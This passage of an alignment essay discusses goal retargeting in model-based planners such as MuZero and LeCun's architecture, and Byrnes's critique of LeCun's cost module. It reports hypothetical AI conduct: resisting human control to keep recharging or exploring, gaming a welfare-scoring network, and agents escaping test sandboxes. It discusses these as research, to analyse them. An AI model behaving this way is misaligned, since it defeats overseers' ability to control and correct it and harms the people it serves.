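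Another commenter on Wentworth's post argued that if someone retargeted the chess program Stockfish to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its knowledge of winning positions and its tables of solved endgames would become useless. A retargeted AI might therefore lose to rivals that kept their original goals. Someone replied that an AI capable of general reasoning would still be competent enough after retargeting, and that people with such good tools could retarget its rivals too. Both could be right, since MuZero would lose much of its skill at first if its objective were swapped, and further training could reduce that loss.

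In a forum exchange about MuZero-like designs, one participant doubted that an agent trained to pursue a model's "predicted diamond" signal would maximise diamonds, because nobody understands how a newly trained agent represents its goals or how those goals direct its behaviour. The reply was that no second agent is needed. A single agent could combine a learned world model, a planning engine and a hand-written utility function that counts diamonds, and on this view the learned parts could cause no problem in a simulation where the model was perfect.

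This reply works for a planner like PlaNet, whose search has no learned parts. The participant who gave it allowed the planning engine to learn action and value estimates for efficiency but treated them as optional, whereas MuZero's search fails without them. Once a designer trains these estimates for diamonds, a milder form of the original doubt applies, because they may be poor guides to diamonds even if the utility function is correct. In Nijjer's experiment, the actor didn't reliably recover a forgotten skill, although the world model still predicted the reward well.

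An old goal can also remain in two other parts of LeCun's architecture, the critic and the configurator. The critic learns to predict future costs, so it has to change whenever the costs do. The configurator adjusts the perception module and the world model for each task, as well as the cost. Meta AI's account leaves open how to train the critic and the configurator. Two of the four faults behind the LoCA failures, outdated values and predictions that depend on the old policy, also lie outside the reward predictor.

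### Writing the goal in the model's terms

All of these proposals require someone to express the new objective in terms of latent states, which is harder for some goals than for others. Small networks could extract positions and speeds from PlaNet's latent states, so a rule about where a robot's arm may go seems feasible. But the model also has to retain the details that the objective depends on. LeWorldModel's predictions were barely sensitive to changes of colour, and value equivalence allows a model like MuZero's to leave out a lamp that never affected the reward.

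Goals such as "what the user intends" are much further from what these experiments tested. *The pointer resolution problem* (2024) argues that a model's concept of what people care about may be very fuzzy, because its training never needed a precise one. Retargeting a search at that concept would then leave much of the goal undefined. Another comment on Wentworth's post extended retargeting to agents with hand-built planners and pointed out that an AI early in training hasn't yet learned the concept it is supposed to pursue. It therefore needs some safe way of learning before it can receive its final goal.

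In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), alignment researcher Steven Byrnes examines how one might write LeCun's intrinsic cost. He develops LeCun's brief remarks about empathy and social drives into a concrete method. People watch video from a robot's cameras and rate each frame on questions such as whether nearby humans are happy, praising the robot or in pain. A network learns to predict the ratings, and the designers freeze it inside the cost module.

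Byrnes describes an AI that straps people to beds and keeps them on a heroin drip, so that they thank it constantly. The scene could score 10 out of 10 for happiness and praise and 0 for pain, the best possible result. He doesn't claim an AI would necessarily do exactly this, but he guesses that some failure of this kind is fairly likely. The simple rules on LeCun's list avoid this particular problem because they concern physical events, but it still affects empathy and subservience, which matter most for LeCun's claim that the system would stay under control.

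Some of the drives that LeCun's 2022 paper suggests could also lead an AI to resist human control. Byrnes argues that an AI penalized for low battery charge has a reason to make sure no one can stop it recharging, and that a curious AI has a reason to prevent people from limiting what it explores. Designers could remove these drives, but Byrnes thinks that the AI may need curiosity to learn at all, and that many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create similar incentives.

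Byrnes pointed out in a discussion of his critique that the latent states keep changing while the world model learns, so an immutable cost module that reads them could gradually come to measure something else. Designers could freeze the encoder, as DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC do, but then the AI couldn't learn to perceive anything the encoder had missed. An immutable module would also prevent people from correcting any mistakes in the guardrails.

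### What search does to an imperfect objective

Even a cost that is accurate on ordinary examples may fail when a planner optimizes it. Byrnes points out that the network that scores human welfare and the critic that predicts future costs would both have to work far outside their training data. The planner makes this harder because it searches for whatever they rate most highly. His example is an AI that finds films of happy people rewarding and edits them until odd textures cause the scoring network to give extreme ratings.

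Existing planners exploit errors in their world models in a similar way. On Tian and colleagues' door task, more search improved the predicted result but lowered the real success rate. In the diamond exchange, the participant defending the design argued that errors in the model or the planning don't necessarily push an agent strongly towards some other goal. The door task fits that narrow claim, because the plans failed without leading the agent to pursue another goal. An error in the objective is different, because an agent that counts pictures of diamonds as diamonds has a consistent goal and can plan competently for it.

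As a partial remedy, LeCun's slides describe a world model that can represent several possible outcomes of a plan, so that the planner can prepare for the worst of them instead of the average. A similar precaution, penalising plans for which several versions of a model gave different predictions, raised success on the door task. Such precautions protect only against errors where the model's predictions are uncertain. If every version makes the same mistake, for example because no recording shows a near collision, their predictions agree and the plan looks safe.

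The AI also has to learn about unfamiliar situations. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview by James Manyika, LeCun suggests that an AI that is uncertain what an action will do should take it and correct its model. This would help with the third premise. In the cheetah comparison, only the agent that had sought out uncertainty could later run backward and flip. But the AI would then be trying actions that a cautious planner would avoid, so the designer has to decide where exploration is acceptable before the guardrails can rely on the model.

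### Two readings of separability

If an AI's competence survives a change of goal, a designer who discovers a bad objective can correct it without retraining the AI. Wentworth's plan and LeCun's task cost are meant to allow this. But the AI can then pursue a bad goal just as competently. Sobal and colleagues made a planner that approached targets flee from a chaser instead by reversing the sign of its cost. Anyone able to make such a change could make a harmful one as easily, or make it by mistake. This is why Wentworth considers a slightly wrong target so dangerous, and why Byrnes thinks designers should solve the problem of the cost module before building the rest.

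LeCun accepts that objectives can be wrong but regards the risk as an engineering problem. In Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), he blames badly designed sandboxes for recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, including the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. He says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Those agents weren't built on his architecture, so the incidents don't test it. But if his description is right, competent systems caused harm while following their instructions, and a replaceable objective wouldn't prevent that by itself.

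If the model is tied to the goal it was trained for, as Shah expects of real systems and as MuZero's loss encourages, an AI given a new goal loses some of its capability, at least until it has gathered new experience. This makes the AI less useful to someone who steals or misdirects it, but also harder to correct. A correction can also appear to have worked when it hasn't. For example, an agent like TD-MPC2 with a new reward predictor but its old value function might seem to pursue only the new goal when tested on short tasks.

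Reward-free training, especially with broad exploration, moves a system towards the first case, because the same model can then serve more goals, good and bad. Bengio would build a model without giving it a goal. Robert Wiblin explains that Bengio's "Scientist AI" is a predictor that, like a weather model, has no preference about outcomes. It would first serve as a guardrail for other AIs, and might later become part of an agent. LeCun argues, by contrast, that an AI needs an objective to be useful and that language models are unsafe because they have none. But a predictor like Bengio's could be used as the world model in LeCun's architecture, and whoever added the planner and cost functions would then choose the goals it served.
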